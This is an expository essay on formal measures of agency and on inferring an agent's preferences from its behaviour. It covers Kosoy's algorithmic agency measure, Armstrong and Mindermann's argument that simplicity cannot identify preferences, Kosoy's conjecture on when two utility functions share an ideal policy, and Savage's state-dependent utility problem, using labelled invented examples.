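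The contrived utility function now does badly. The agent's own policy always does as well as the agent, so min K(π′) is at most K(π). Stating the contrived function means describing the whole policy, which also takes about K(π) bits, so the difference between the two is about zero at best. A utility function that gives every history the same number does no better, because even the shortest possible program can match the agent at it.

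One reader of the proposal doubted that any utility function could score above zero. A short program can convert any policy into a utility function that rewards it. If a shorter description of the utility function always gave a shorter description of the policy, no policy could be much more complex than its utility function. Kosoy answered that this is true only of contrived functions. For other functions, the policy can be far more complex, because a goal may be easy to state but hard to achieve.

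Kosoy once thought that program length could never give a positive score, because we can describe any optimal policy as "the best policy for U and ζ", which takes only a few bits more than U and ζ. She later realised that this phrase may describe a policy without being a program for it. For ζ she uses the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives simple environments more weight, much as Υ does. No program can compute this prior exactly, and for many utility functions no program can compute the best policy either. Programs can only approximate that policy, and they may have to keep getting longer to get closer to it.

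AIXI therefore gets an infinite score. It is optimal for its utility function, and if no program does as well, no finite length is enough to match it. (This holds only for suitable utility functions. If U depends on just the first 100 steps, say, a finite table of the best actions would match AIXI.)

A computable policy can score at most about K(π), because its own program is always enough to match it. Kosoy suggests thinking of the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

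The score has no upper limit that applies to all computable policies. Suppose no program can compute the best policy for a simple utility function U. There are finitely many programs shorter than n bits, so one of them does best, and longer programs can beat it. Let π be the shortest program that beats it. Any policy that matches π also beats all the programs under n bits, so it can't be shorter than π. Then min K(π′) equals K(π), and the score is at least K(π) − K(U), which is close to K(π) because U is simple.

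Changing the language has only a limited effect on the score. If the translator between two languages is 500 bits long, each of the two lengths in the formula changes by at most 500 bits, and the score by at most 1,000. A score of 50,000 would mean much the same in both languages, but a score of 300 in one could be zero in the other. For g₀, this limit applies only if we keep the prior fixed when we change the language used to measure length. If we also use the new language to define the prior, we face Leike and Hutter's problem again.

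### When the prior is unknown

Kosoy's full measure, which she published in 2023 as the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure* (ADAM), searches for the agent's prior as well:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ with E[U | π′, ζ_M] ≥ E[U | π, ζ_M].

M is a programming language, and ζ_M is the Solomonoff prior defined by that language. An agent has unusual beliefs if its language has short programs for unusual worlds. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that produces both the utility function U and the language M. It can be less than K(U) + K(M) if the two have parts in common. We measure all these lengths in one reference language, and here too, changing the reference language changes g by at most a constant.

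Suppose that, for the chess player who brings his queen out early, the belief that grandmasters overlook the four-move checkmate takes 30 extra bits to state. Attributing that belief to him improves the score only if doing so makes his success more than 30 bits harder to match.

The same penalty also deals with the trap. Leike and Hutter calculated that, to imitate the rigged language, a standard language's programs must be longer by roughly the complexity of the protected policy plus that of the threshold. So if we explain an agent's behaviour by a prior under which doing anything else leads to disaster, the penalty for that prior is about K(π) bits, which leaves nothing of the score.

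### Counting random policies

Kosoy also defined a variant that counts policies, as the chess example did:

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log₂(1/p) − K(U, M) ],

where p is the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as π. The random policies come from randomly written programs, so simple policies are more likely to turn up.

Suppose a robot passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume a fixed prior that makes all of them equally likely. The robot ends up at a door that four of the policies reach, which gives log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. If the goal "reach the door" takes 3 bits to state, that goal scores 8 − 3 = 5.

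| Supposed aim | Policies that do as well | Bits for success | Bits to state the aim | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the door | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the door by way of the kitchen | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Turn left at the first junction | 512 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Make exactly these ten turns | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

(All figures invented.)

The last row is the contrived utility function. Only one policy satisfies it, but we have to list all ten turns to state it. The robot did go by way of the kitchen, but mentioning this adds 2 bits to the description and only 1 bit of difficulty, because it halves the number of policies that do as well. We should make the aim more specific only when doing so adds more bits of difficulty than of description.

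An agent can score well without succeeding completely. Suppose the utility function gives 1 for reaching the door and a little less for each room short of it. A second robot takes one wrong turn and stops in the next room, and 32 of the 1,024 policies do at least that well. Its score is log₂(1,024/32) − 3 = 2. We would still conclude, with less confidence, that it was trying to reach the door.

A robot that tosses a coin at each junction will probably get a low score. Its turns are hard to describe, but they rarely serve any simple aim. We can also bound how often chance produces a high score. Contrived functions never score above zero, so we can leave them out. For a 3-bit aim, a policy scores 5 or more only if at most four of the 1,024 policies do at least as well. For an aim that takes k bits, the limit is 1,024/2^(5+k). If we write the aims so that no description is the beginning of another,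 the weights 2^(−k) add up to at most 1. So at most 1,024/2⁵ = 32 policies can score 5 or more on any aim, and the coin-tossing robot has at most a 1 in 32 chance of following one of them.

Kosoy similarly conjectured that if a computable process generates policies at random, their average g should not be much higher than the complexity of the process. If this is true, a high g is strong evidence that something other than chance produced the policy.

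The counting variant never scores a policy much higher than g does. If the shortest successful program has 40 bits, a random program will match it with probability about 2⁻⁴⁰, so log₂(1/p) can't be much above 40. But the score can be lower. If about a million 50-bit programs also succeed, their combined probability is about 2⁻³⁰, which reduces the score to about 30 bits. Kosoy doesn't know whether such gaps can grow without limit. She also defined a third version, which averages over utility functions and languages instead of choosing the best pair.

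She slightly prefers g, because she can't prove that the variants give policies scores close to their full complexity. But the counting variant is easier to estimate, at least when scores are low. To find p, we can generate random policies and see how many do as well. A few thousand would be enough for the robot at the door, but for a score of 40 bits we would need more than a trillion. With g, a short program that matches the agent shows that the score for that aim can't exceed the program's length. To show that the score is high, we would have to prove that no shorter program matches it, and there is no general method for that.

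### The short program that tries everything

A program that searches through every possibility can be very short and still perform extremely well. Since g counts only program length, such a program gets a low score. It also lowers the scores of other agents, because it can match their performance.

Some more invented figures show the effect on the chess player. A program that follows every line of play to the end needs to contain only the rules and the definition of a win. A program that searches one move ahead also needs to contain the value of each piece, so it could well be longer. The table leaves out the bits for the rules, which all three programs share. It also assumes that the full search visits each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions once, so the logarithm of its running time adds 146 bits.

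| Program | Length in bits | Length plus log₂ of running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches every line of play to the end | 80 | 226 |
| Looks one move ahead and counts pieces | 100 | 110 |
| Plays like a grandmaster at normal speed | 5,000 | 5,030 |

(Lengths and the two shorter running times invented.)

Suppose "win" takes 20 bits to state. If only length counts, the full search is the shortest program that matches either the weak player or a grandmaster, so both score 80 − 20 = 60 for wanting to win. If running time also counts, looking one move ahead becomes the least demanding way to match the weak player, who scores 90. The full search is still the least demanding way to match the grandmaster, who scores 206.

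Another reader made a more general version of this objection. A program that searches for the best way to maximise a utility function Û and stops after n steps has length about c + K(Û) + K(n), where c is the length of the search procedure. The Ackermann function A(k, k) grows so fast that even A(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. Setting n = A(k, k) therefore allows an enormous number of steps, while the program takes only about c + K(Û) + log₂ k bits.

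The reader then considered the utility function U that gives this program its best score. If U is at most c bits simpler than Û, the program's own length limits the score to about 2c + log₂ k. If U is simpler still, we can compare the program with one that directly searches for the best way to maximise U. As long as the direct search does at least as well at maximising U, the score is no more than about c + log₂ k. The reader admitted that this condition may not always hold, but thought that exceptions would be strange.

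If c is 2,000 bits and k is 1,000, the program scores at most about 4,010, however close it comes to the best possible result. AIXI, which the program imitates, has an infinite score. Programs with very high scores must contain information that no shorter program could compute, however long it ran. One example is the digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs eventually stop. It would be odd if an agent needed to know such things to count as highly intelligent.

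Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the problem, and that she regards the version without limits on computation as a toy model. A realistic version should charge for computation too. She had already sketched one, in which a program first builds a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the agent's action at each step. The cost C of a policy has five parts:

- the length of the program
- the time the circuit takes at each step, measured by its size
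- the memory the circuit needs
- the time the program takes to build the circuit
- the memory the program needs to build it

Building the circuit is like training a neural network, and running it is like using the trained network. Kosoy takes the logarithm of the times, so that searching through all strings of n bits counts about as much as storing n bits in the program. She then multiplies each part by a weight and adds up the results. The weight for program length is 1, and she leaves the others unspecified.

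Under this version, a policy scores at least g if, for some utility function U and prior ζ, every policy π that does as well has C(π) of at least C(U) + g plus a penalty for the prior. The penalty depends on how far ζ differs from a standard prior that favours environments that are simple to describe and take little computation. Scores can be high because it is often much harder to achieve a goal than to check whether one has achieved it. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, but forcing it against a good player takes a great deal of computation or knowledge.

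Legg and Hutter argued against making resources part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Kosoy's measure doesn't have this implication, because it depends on the fewest resources needed to do as well as the agent, not on the resources the agent itself uses. If the rat and the human had the same policy, they would get the same score.

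The choice of prices is a more serious difficulty, and Kosoy has not said which ones we should use. If we triple the price of time in the chess example, the weak player's score rises from 90 to 110, while the grandmaster's rises from 206 to 498. Kosoy thinks that raising prices can never lower a score by more than a constant. If so, an agent that counts as highly intelligent when the price of computation is low will still do so when it is high. But an agent may look intelligent only at high prices, and different prices could favour different utility functions for the same agent.

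She has said that a better version should replace the Solomonoff prior with a "frugal" one, built from hypotheses that an agent could feasibly compute with. Around the end of 2024, she listed the advances in her research programme since she published g. They included a method by her student Ali Cataltepe for taking running time into account, and her own early results towards a frugal prior, which she described as still very much an open problem. The list didn't include a new version of g.

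## Does one preference system come out best?

We can use Kosoy's measures to infer what an agent wants only if one utility function scores clearly higher than all others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the best-known reason to doubt that behaviour can single out one set of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI following Occam's razor, by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, could conclude that people want nothing, or the opposite of what they really want.

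### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a person who passes through a series of states and takes one action in each. The person has a reward function R, which gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. The person's *planner* (p) turns rewards into behaviour by taking any reward function and returning a policy. It contains all the person's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and short-sightedness. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

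For the weak chess player, the natural pair is a reward for winning and a planner that looks one move ahead and overrates captures. But many other pairs produce the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose the planner that ignores the reward function and returns the policy. So the player might want to win, to lose or to keep his knights on black squares. His behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that can produce his policy does so for some reward function.

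If we don't know an agent's planner, its behaviour may not reveal its preferences. Suppose a walker at a fork prefers either the left path or the right one. There are four possible planners: always go left, always go right, take the preferred path, and take the other path. We see her go left. If she prefers left, her planner is either "always go left" or "take the preferred path". If she prefers right, it is either "always go left" or "take the other path". Two planners fit each preference, so if we began by thinking all four equally likely, we have learned nothing about what she prefers.

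If we instead began 90% confident that she takes the path she prefers, and split the other 10% equally among the other planners, seeing her go left would make us 93% confident that she prefers left. But we could not have got that initial 90% from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about how things are don't imply how they ought to be without a further assumption.

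More observation wouldn't help, because the observer is assumed to know the whole policy already and can predict what the person would do in every state. This makes the problem worse than two kinds of ambiguity that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew about. The first is that doubling all the rewards doesn't change anyone's choices, but this doesn't matter because their preferences stay the same too. The second is that different preferences can lead to the same choice. Someone who always drives to work by the coast road may love the sea or hate paying the motorway toll. We can find out which by watching what they do when the motorway is free, but only if we can rely on them to choose well.

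### What a wrong answer could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly an AI could serve someone whose reward function it doesn't know. They measure this by *regret*, the difference between the most reward that any policy could expect and what the AI's policy can expect:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Here π is the AI's policy and R is the person's reward function. Using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal, they conclude that

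max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half as large as regret can ever be.

Suppose an assistant must press one of two buttons for someone. One is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and the assistant has no idea which is which. The largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0 and so a regret of 1, which is half the maximum. With ten buttons, one worth 1 and the rest −1, a random choice has an expected value of −0.8 and a regret of 1.8, so half the maximum is the most favourable case.

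This theorem is less original than the rest of the argument. In the paper's 2018 NeurIPS reviews, one referee noted that the planner plays the same role as the corruption in Everitt's setting, and recommended emphasising the simplicity results more. The theorem also covers only the worst case. An AI with any justified opinion about which reward functions are likely could do much better on average, and the usual way to form such an opinion is to prefer simple explanations.

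### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its description complexity. They then construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. For the chess player, these are:

- (p_π, 0). He wants nothing, and his planner makes the moves he makes whatever the rewards are.
- (p_g, R_π). He gets 1 for each move he actually makes and 0 for any other, and his planner is *greedy*, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
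- (−p_g, −R_π). He loses 1 for each move he actually makes, and his planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An AI that accepted R_π would help him keep making the same blunders. If it accepted −R_π, it would try to prevent every move he was about to make.

All three pairs are about as short as a compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy has 100 bits, and programs for simple conversions, such as applying a planner to a reward function, take about 5. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives us the policy. If a pair had fewer than 95 bits, we could write the policy in fewer than 100, which is impossible. We can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with a short conversion. The pair in which the player wants nothing has at most 105 bits, so no compatible pair can be more than about 10 bits shorter.

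Another kind of rival to the natural pair reverses both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so whenever (p, R) fits someone's behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too. For example, the chess player's moves also fit someone who wants to lose but plans as if every aim were its opposite, looking one move ahead and overrating captures. This description is only a few bits longer than the natural one, so a preference for simplicity gives an AI hardly any reason to help the player win rather than lose.

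Armstrong and Mindermann considered several ways to change the measure of simplicity. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would not exclude the pair in which the player wants nothing, because its reward function is the simplest possible. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone would not exclude the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring both to be roughly equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, the player might want nothing on odd-numbered moves and, on even-numbered moves, want to make exactly the moves he makes.

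Penalising running time doesn't help either. The planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner might have to run the policy once for each legal move to compare the moves' rewards. With 30 legal moves, this would add only about 5 bits if the penalty is the logarithm of the running time. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to avoid most of the delay, by letting the planner read the reward function's code and identify which policy it rewards.

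In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares such rivals to the theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favour general relativity over the angels, and physicists can ignore the difference. The difference between rival sets of preferences can't be ignored, because an AI would act on them.

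A commenter there gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want the coffee, or she may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. We tend to find both explanations reasonable. But an AI could equally conclude that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake, because people who tried it would be happy and act as though they wanted more.

### How much of this is proved

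The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the natural pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for *c-reasonable* languages, in which none of the conversions they need adds more than c bits. They can't say exactly how small c must be, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. A NeurIPS referee of an earlier draft pointed out that the result means little if c is large, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c. But the conversions only involve steps like ignoring an input, reversing a sign or picking the largest number from a list, and ordinary programming languages can express these briefly.

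They conjecture, but do not prove, that the natural pair for a human being is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Part of their case is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would have to include the size of such effects for that person in every situation. This alone doesn't establish the conjecture, because the person's policy already specifies what they would pay for chocolate after seeing any number.

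Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a study of choices between gambles disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard the arguments. So we would need extra information about whose judgement to follow to say which pair is the natural one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes.

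But their main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if a short program could turn any person's policy into the natural pair, that pair would only be about as short as the degenerate pairs and its own reversed version, so preferring short descriptions would still not identify the right pair.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy thinks we can find out an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. For each possible aim, her method takes the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent at achieving it, and subtracts the length of the aim itself. It then picks the aim with the largest difference, rather than looking for the shortest pair.

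The next table compares the two approaches for the chess player. It uses the earlier assumptions that "win" takes 20 bits to state and that an 80-bit program could match him at winning by searching every line of play.

| What he wants | Planner that explains his moves | Length of the pair | Shortest program that does as well | Length of the aim | Kosoy's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
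| Nothing | Makes his moves whatever he wants | 105 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| To make exactly his moves | Greedy | 105 | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| To avoid exactly his moves | Takes the worst action | 110 | 5 | 105 | −100 |
| To win | Looks one move ahead, overrates captures | 130 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| To lose | Reverses the aim, then does the same | 135 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

(All lengths in bits, and all invented.)

The natural pair is longer than all three degenerate pairs, but winning scores highest by a wide margin. The contrived utility function, which rewards exactly his moves, again scores about zero.

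A short "wrapper" can turn any policy into a utility function that rewards that policy. A reader asked whether Kosoy meant to use the few bits the wrapper adds to distinguish agents with goals from agents without them. She replied that she considered this a very large addition, because the number of added bits has to be well below zero before a policy counts as evidence of a goal.

The two methods also treat mistakes differently. A compatible pair has to reproduce all the player's blunders, so its length includes a description of them. Kosoy measures only how well he does overall. His blunders lower his expected utility, which makes him easier to match, but she doesn't need to explain why he made them. The theorems about which compatible pairs are shortest don't apply to her method, because she isn't choosing between such pairs.

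### The assumption that agents try to succeed

Kosoy can ignore planners because she has in effect chosen one. She always counts higher expected utility as greater success, which excludes the reversed pair by treating the agent as a maximiser, though perhaps a poor one.

We could also reverse Kosoy's measure. For each utility function, we would take the length of the shortest program that does *no better* than the agent and subtract the length of the function. For "to lose", the program must lose no more often than the player does, which means winning at least as often. The shortest such program again has 80 bits, so the score is 80 − 20 = 60. We would then conclude that the player wants to lose and is remarkably bad at it. His moves give us no reason to prefer the original measure to the reversed one.

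We do have a reason, but it comes from what we mean by wanting, as in Lewis's argument about the desire for money. Armstrong and Mindermann use *normative assumptions* to mean beliefs, not drawn from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Kosoy makes both kinds of assumption, since she favours short utility functions and treats agents as maximisers.

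So Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to identify an agent's preferences. Kosoy is right that the task still isn't hopeless, and that a very general assumption can exclude the contrived function and the reversed pair. They also disagree less than it first seems, because Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

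It is less clear that the method finds the right preferences for the coffee drinker. A program that does nothing drinks no coffee, so hardly any aim is easier to achieve than "drink less coffee". Getting coffee every morning takes a longer program, which has to find a café and pay. Kosoy's method will therefore tend to credit her with wanting the coffee. Any serious efforts to give it up are also part of her policy and might change the result. But if she only says she wants to stop, the method may treat a habit she regrets as her goal.

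### Rocks and geniuses

Several sensible functions might score almost equally well, even if every contrived one scores badly. The choice of programming language could then determine which function ranks first, since changing the language could shift scores by as much as 1,000 bits in the earlier example.

This makes the answer arbitrary for a rock. If a 5-bit program can implement "do nothing", no utility function can score above 5 bits. "Lie still" might lead "stay out of the sea" by two bits in one language and trail it by 50 in another. Kosoy expects this and isn't worried by it, because there is no standard way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. A method that gave the same answer in every language would be attributing a preference to the rock that it doesn't have.

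She hopes the instability will disappear for a highly intelligent agent. If one utility function scores 50,000 and the next best scores 20,000, a change of 1,000 can't reverse their order. But a high score isn't enough, since a very different function might score 49,900. We need to know whether this could happen with a highly intelligent agent.

### Two utility functions with one ideal policy

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, approached this through an extreme case. She assumed that we know the agent's prior, which sets aside the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences, and that the agent's policy is the best possible one for some computable utility function, as AIXI's would be. She then conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions U₁ and U₂, they must be *locally equivalent*. This means that for every infinite history, we can find a point in it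 such that all histories with the same beginning up to that point satisfy

U₁(h) = α · U₂(h) + β,

for some fixed α above zero and some fixed β. Within such a group of histories, the two functions differ only in their scale and their zero point, so they rank all outcomes and gambles in the same way.

The numbers α and β may differ from one group to another, because small changes to a utility function often don't change what is best. Suppose an agent can go left or right at the first step, and right is far better. If we add 0.01 to the utility of every history that begins with left, the agent will still go right. The old and new functions are locally equivalent, with a different β for the histories that begin with left.

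A reader asked whether the conjecture should allow more than a change of scale and zero point, since squaring a utility function between 0 and 1, for instance, leaves the order of outcomes unchanged. Kosoy answered that squaring changes the expected utilities. Someone who values a sure outcome at 0.6 will prefer it to an even chance of outcomes worth 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. After squaring, the sure outcome is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the preference reverses.

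The same reader then asked about changing the value of situations that the agent never reaches. A program that plays Go will presumably play the same winning strategy if we lower the value of some bizarre position from −1 to −1.01. Kosoy replied that this idea shows the conjecture is false. U₂ can be the same as U₁, except that it assigns 0 to every history in which the agent takes some action it never actually takes.

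Suppose a man cares about his family and never walks into a casino. A second utility function is the same as his, except that it assigns 0 to every outcome once he has walked into one. Staying out is ideal under both functions. But after he walks in, his own function still assigns different values to his family doing well and doing badly, so no choice of α and β can make the two functions match.

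His policy contains evidence about which function is right, because it includes what he would do if he *had* walked in. Perhaps he would leave at once to get home for his daughter's birthday. The conjecture doesn't use this evidence, because a policy counts as ideal if it has the highest expected utility from the start, and what he would do inside a casino doesn't affect that if he never enters one.

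### The suggested repairs

Kosoy suggested four ways to repair the conjecture. One is to require that the agent's policy be ideal after every possible history, including histories in which it takes actions it never actually takes. This would let us take into account what the man would do inside the casino. But she doesn't know how to extend the requirement to agents with finite scores, which make mistakes and so don't follow an ideal policy even in familiar situations.

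She also suggested using *instrumental* reward functions, which depend only on how the world would respond to the agent's actions from then on. A function like this couldn't treat two situations differently just because the man had reached one of them through a casino.

Another option is to let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it does. Since almost any observation might turn up whatever the agent does, changing the value of what follows could then change which policy is best. But a commenter found a counterexample to this version too. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step and then sees a green or a red light. Both utility functions depend only on k, the number of green lights before the first red one:

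U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k).

Both functions give an endless run of green lights the value 1. The commenter constructed a prior that assigns probability ¾ to a world where the left button always produces green and the right button always produces red. With this prior, always pressing the left button is ideal for both functions.

The functions aren't locally equivalent, because they rank gambles differently. A run of exactly one green light has a utility of 0.5 under U₁ and about 0.67 under U₂. U₁ therefore ranks a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of no green lights above a sure run of one, while U₂ ranks the sure run higher. The same thing happens however long the run already is. For the two functions to match, α would have to grow by half with each extra green light, so no fixed α works.

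The commenter pointed out a limitation of this counterexample. "Always press the left button" is a very short program, so the agent's score is close to zero. A conjecture restricted to agents with infinite scores might still be true. The commenter suspected that this version would also fail, but found it hard to construct an example. One difficulty may be that U₁ gives more relative weight than U₂ to what happens late in a run. In a more complicated world, the best actions under U₁ and U₂ might therefore differ, so no single policy would be ideal for both. Kosoy has since added a note to her article saying that the conjecture is false as stated, but that other versions might be true.

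The remaining fix is to compare the two functions only on histories the agent's policy can lead to. Kosoy doubts this would be enough for her purposes, because she wants an AI to pursue the agent's goals much better than the agent does.

In an earlier forum discussion, Kosoy had proposed a kind of uniqueness closer to this practical aim. If an agent is sufficiently intelligent relative to two different combinations of utility function and prior, then the best policy for one should be nearly optimal for the other. When a reader objected that this wouldn't tell us which utility function the agent has, she replied that an AI doesn't have to know, as long as its actions serve the right one. By this standard, the two functions for the green lights are equally good, because the AI would press the left button under either. Kosoy thought her formal statement of this idea was false too, but again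 expected that another version might work.

Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only when the agent's score is extremely high. Such an agent already acts almost ideally, so it doesn't need an AI's help. With a less intelligent agent, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more skilfully than the agent does.

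She hopes to avoid this by giving the AI advantages over the agent, such as more possible actions, more observations or faster computation. But these advantages also make it more important to choose the right utility function. A strong chess program playing on the weak player's behalf would reach positions he never reaches himself, and two utility functions that fit his own games equally well might assign different values to those positions.

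## Why can the same choices fit different pairs of beliefs and preferences?

Kosoy's conjecture about ideal policies assumed that we already know the agent's prior. With a real person, we have to infer both the prior and the preferences from the same behaviour. This is hard because choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities. If we overestimate how likely someone thinks an outcome is, we can underestimate how much they care about it and still predict the same choices.

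### One umbrella and two explanations

Ann thinks the chance of rain is 30%. Having an umbrella is worth 10 to her if it rains, and carrying one is worth -2 if it stays dry. Beth thinks the chance is 60%, but she minds getting wet less than Ann does and minds carrying an umbrella more.

| | Chance of rain | Gain from the umbrella if it rains | Cost of carrying it if it stays dry | Expected gain | Expected cost |
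| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Beth | 0.6 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Both women take the umbrella, and both prefer by the same margin to take it rather than go without. If we see a woman leave home with an umbrella, we can't tell whether she is like Ann or like Beth.

It is easy to construct more such pairs. Let p(s) be the probability of a state s, such as rain, and let u(s, a) be the value of action a in that state. Choose any other probabilities p′, as long as no state has a probability of zero. Then define

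u′(s, a) = u(s, a) · p(s) / p′(s).

In every state, p′ times u′ equals p times u, so every action keeps its expected utility. Beth's gain from the umbrella is 10 × 0.3/0.6 = 5, and her cost is 2 × 0.7/0.4 = 3.5. Someone who thought the chance of rain was 90% would make the same choice if their gain were 3.33 and their cost 14.

Giving the women more options doesn't help. If they could also wear a raincoat or call a taxi, we could adjust the values of those options by the same two factors, and the women would still make the same choices.

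Watching them on many mornings may not help either. Suppose Ann believes the forecast and takes her umbrella whenever it puts the chance of rain above about 17%. Beth thinks the odds of rain are always 3.5 times what the forecast implies, and takes her umbrella only when she puts the chance above about 41%. They then take their umbrellas on exactly the same mornings.

Lewis's bubble puzzle also offset a change in probabilities with a change in values, but it relied on a strange hypothesis about places Karl would never visit. Ann and Beth disagree about the weather outside their front doors, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to help them.

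Suppose a helper packs the woman's bag and knows that the true chance of rain is 25%. If she is like Ann, packing the umbrella has an expected gain of 2.5 and an expected loss of 1.5, so the helper should pack it. If she is like Beth, the gain is 1.25 and the loss is about 2.6, so the helper should leave it at home. The two explanations fit the woman's own choices equally well, but they lead to different actions when the helper knows that the true chance is between 17% and 41%. This matters because we usually want a helper who knows more than we do to replace our beliefs with better ones.

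### Savage's theorem

A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 seems to rule this out. Savage imagined someone who is unsure which of several states is true. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the person ranks every possible act. These include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, such as receiving ten euros whatever the weather.

Savage then laid down conditions on the ranking. One, as *Context-dependent Utilities* puts it, is that the preference between two constant acts, given some event, doesn't depend on the event. Someone who prefers ten euros to five if it rains must also prefer ten to five if it stays dry. Another, known as P4, is that the event she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. If she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads when the prize is a bicycle, she must also prefer to bet on rain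 when the prize is a book.

If the ranking meets all the conditions, the person ranks acts by expected utility. The theorem gives her exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale and zero point. This seemed to confirm Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's claim that the bets people would accept show how likely they think events are.

However, the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Savage's conditions ensure that ten euros are better than five in any weather, but not that they are better by the same amount. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if some event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. Savage's theorem gives the event a probability of one half. But her choices also fit a probability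 of one third, if she values every prize twice as much when the event happens. Her ranking of acts meets all of Savage's conditions under either description.

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. An example from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, which Baccelli adapts, shows that it can arise without any unusual tastes. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the government wins the next election, and two dollars if it loses. A voter doesn't mind whether she gets a dollar if the government wins or a dollar if it loses, so she would rather get a euro if it loses, because the euro will then be worth more dollars. We can't tell from her bets which currency is worth the same to her whatever the result. If it is the dollar, she must think the government has an even chance of winning. If it is the euro, and twice the money is worth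 twice as much to her, she must think the government has only a one-in-three chance.

The economist Edi Karni concludes that Savage's probabilities are unique only by convention. The convention is to use utilities that don't vary with the state of the world, and the person's choices don't support this convention over another. Ramsey tried to avoid the difficulty by starting from an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Baccelli replies that this assumes the problem is already solved, since we would need to know her utilities to tell whether she cares about the event in that way.

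Some state-dependent preferences do show up in choices. Someone might prefer to bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella but on sunshine when it is an ice cream, because she values each prize more in that weather. This violates P4. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that dropping P4 from Savage's conditions gives a theory that allows such preferences. But satisfying P4 doesn't show that someone's utilities are the same in every state. If rain doubles the value of every prize to her, her preferences will satisfy P4 and we will still misjudge her beliefs.

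Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also allow utility to depend on events, and find that the probabilities are then no longer unique. They have to give a separate, economic reason for choosing one set as the person's own. Jacques Drèze, another economist, argued that we can identify someone's beliefs only about events they can influence, which would exclude their beliefs about the weather.

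The problem is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility. Imagine a cautious woman who thinks the chance of rain could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and who judges each option by whichever chance makes it look worst. She uses 60% when she considers a picnic, and 30% when she considers selling umbrellas. To explain her choices with other probabilities, we would usually have to rescale the value of outcomes in the rain by one factor for the picnic and another for selling umbrellas. Baccelli shows that if we don't allow the factor to differ between options, we can work out the whole range of probabilities from the choices of someone like her.

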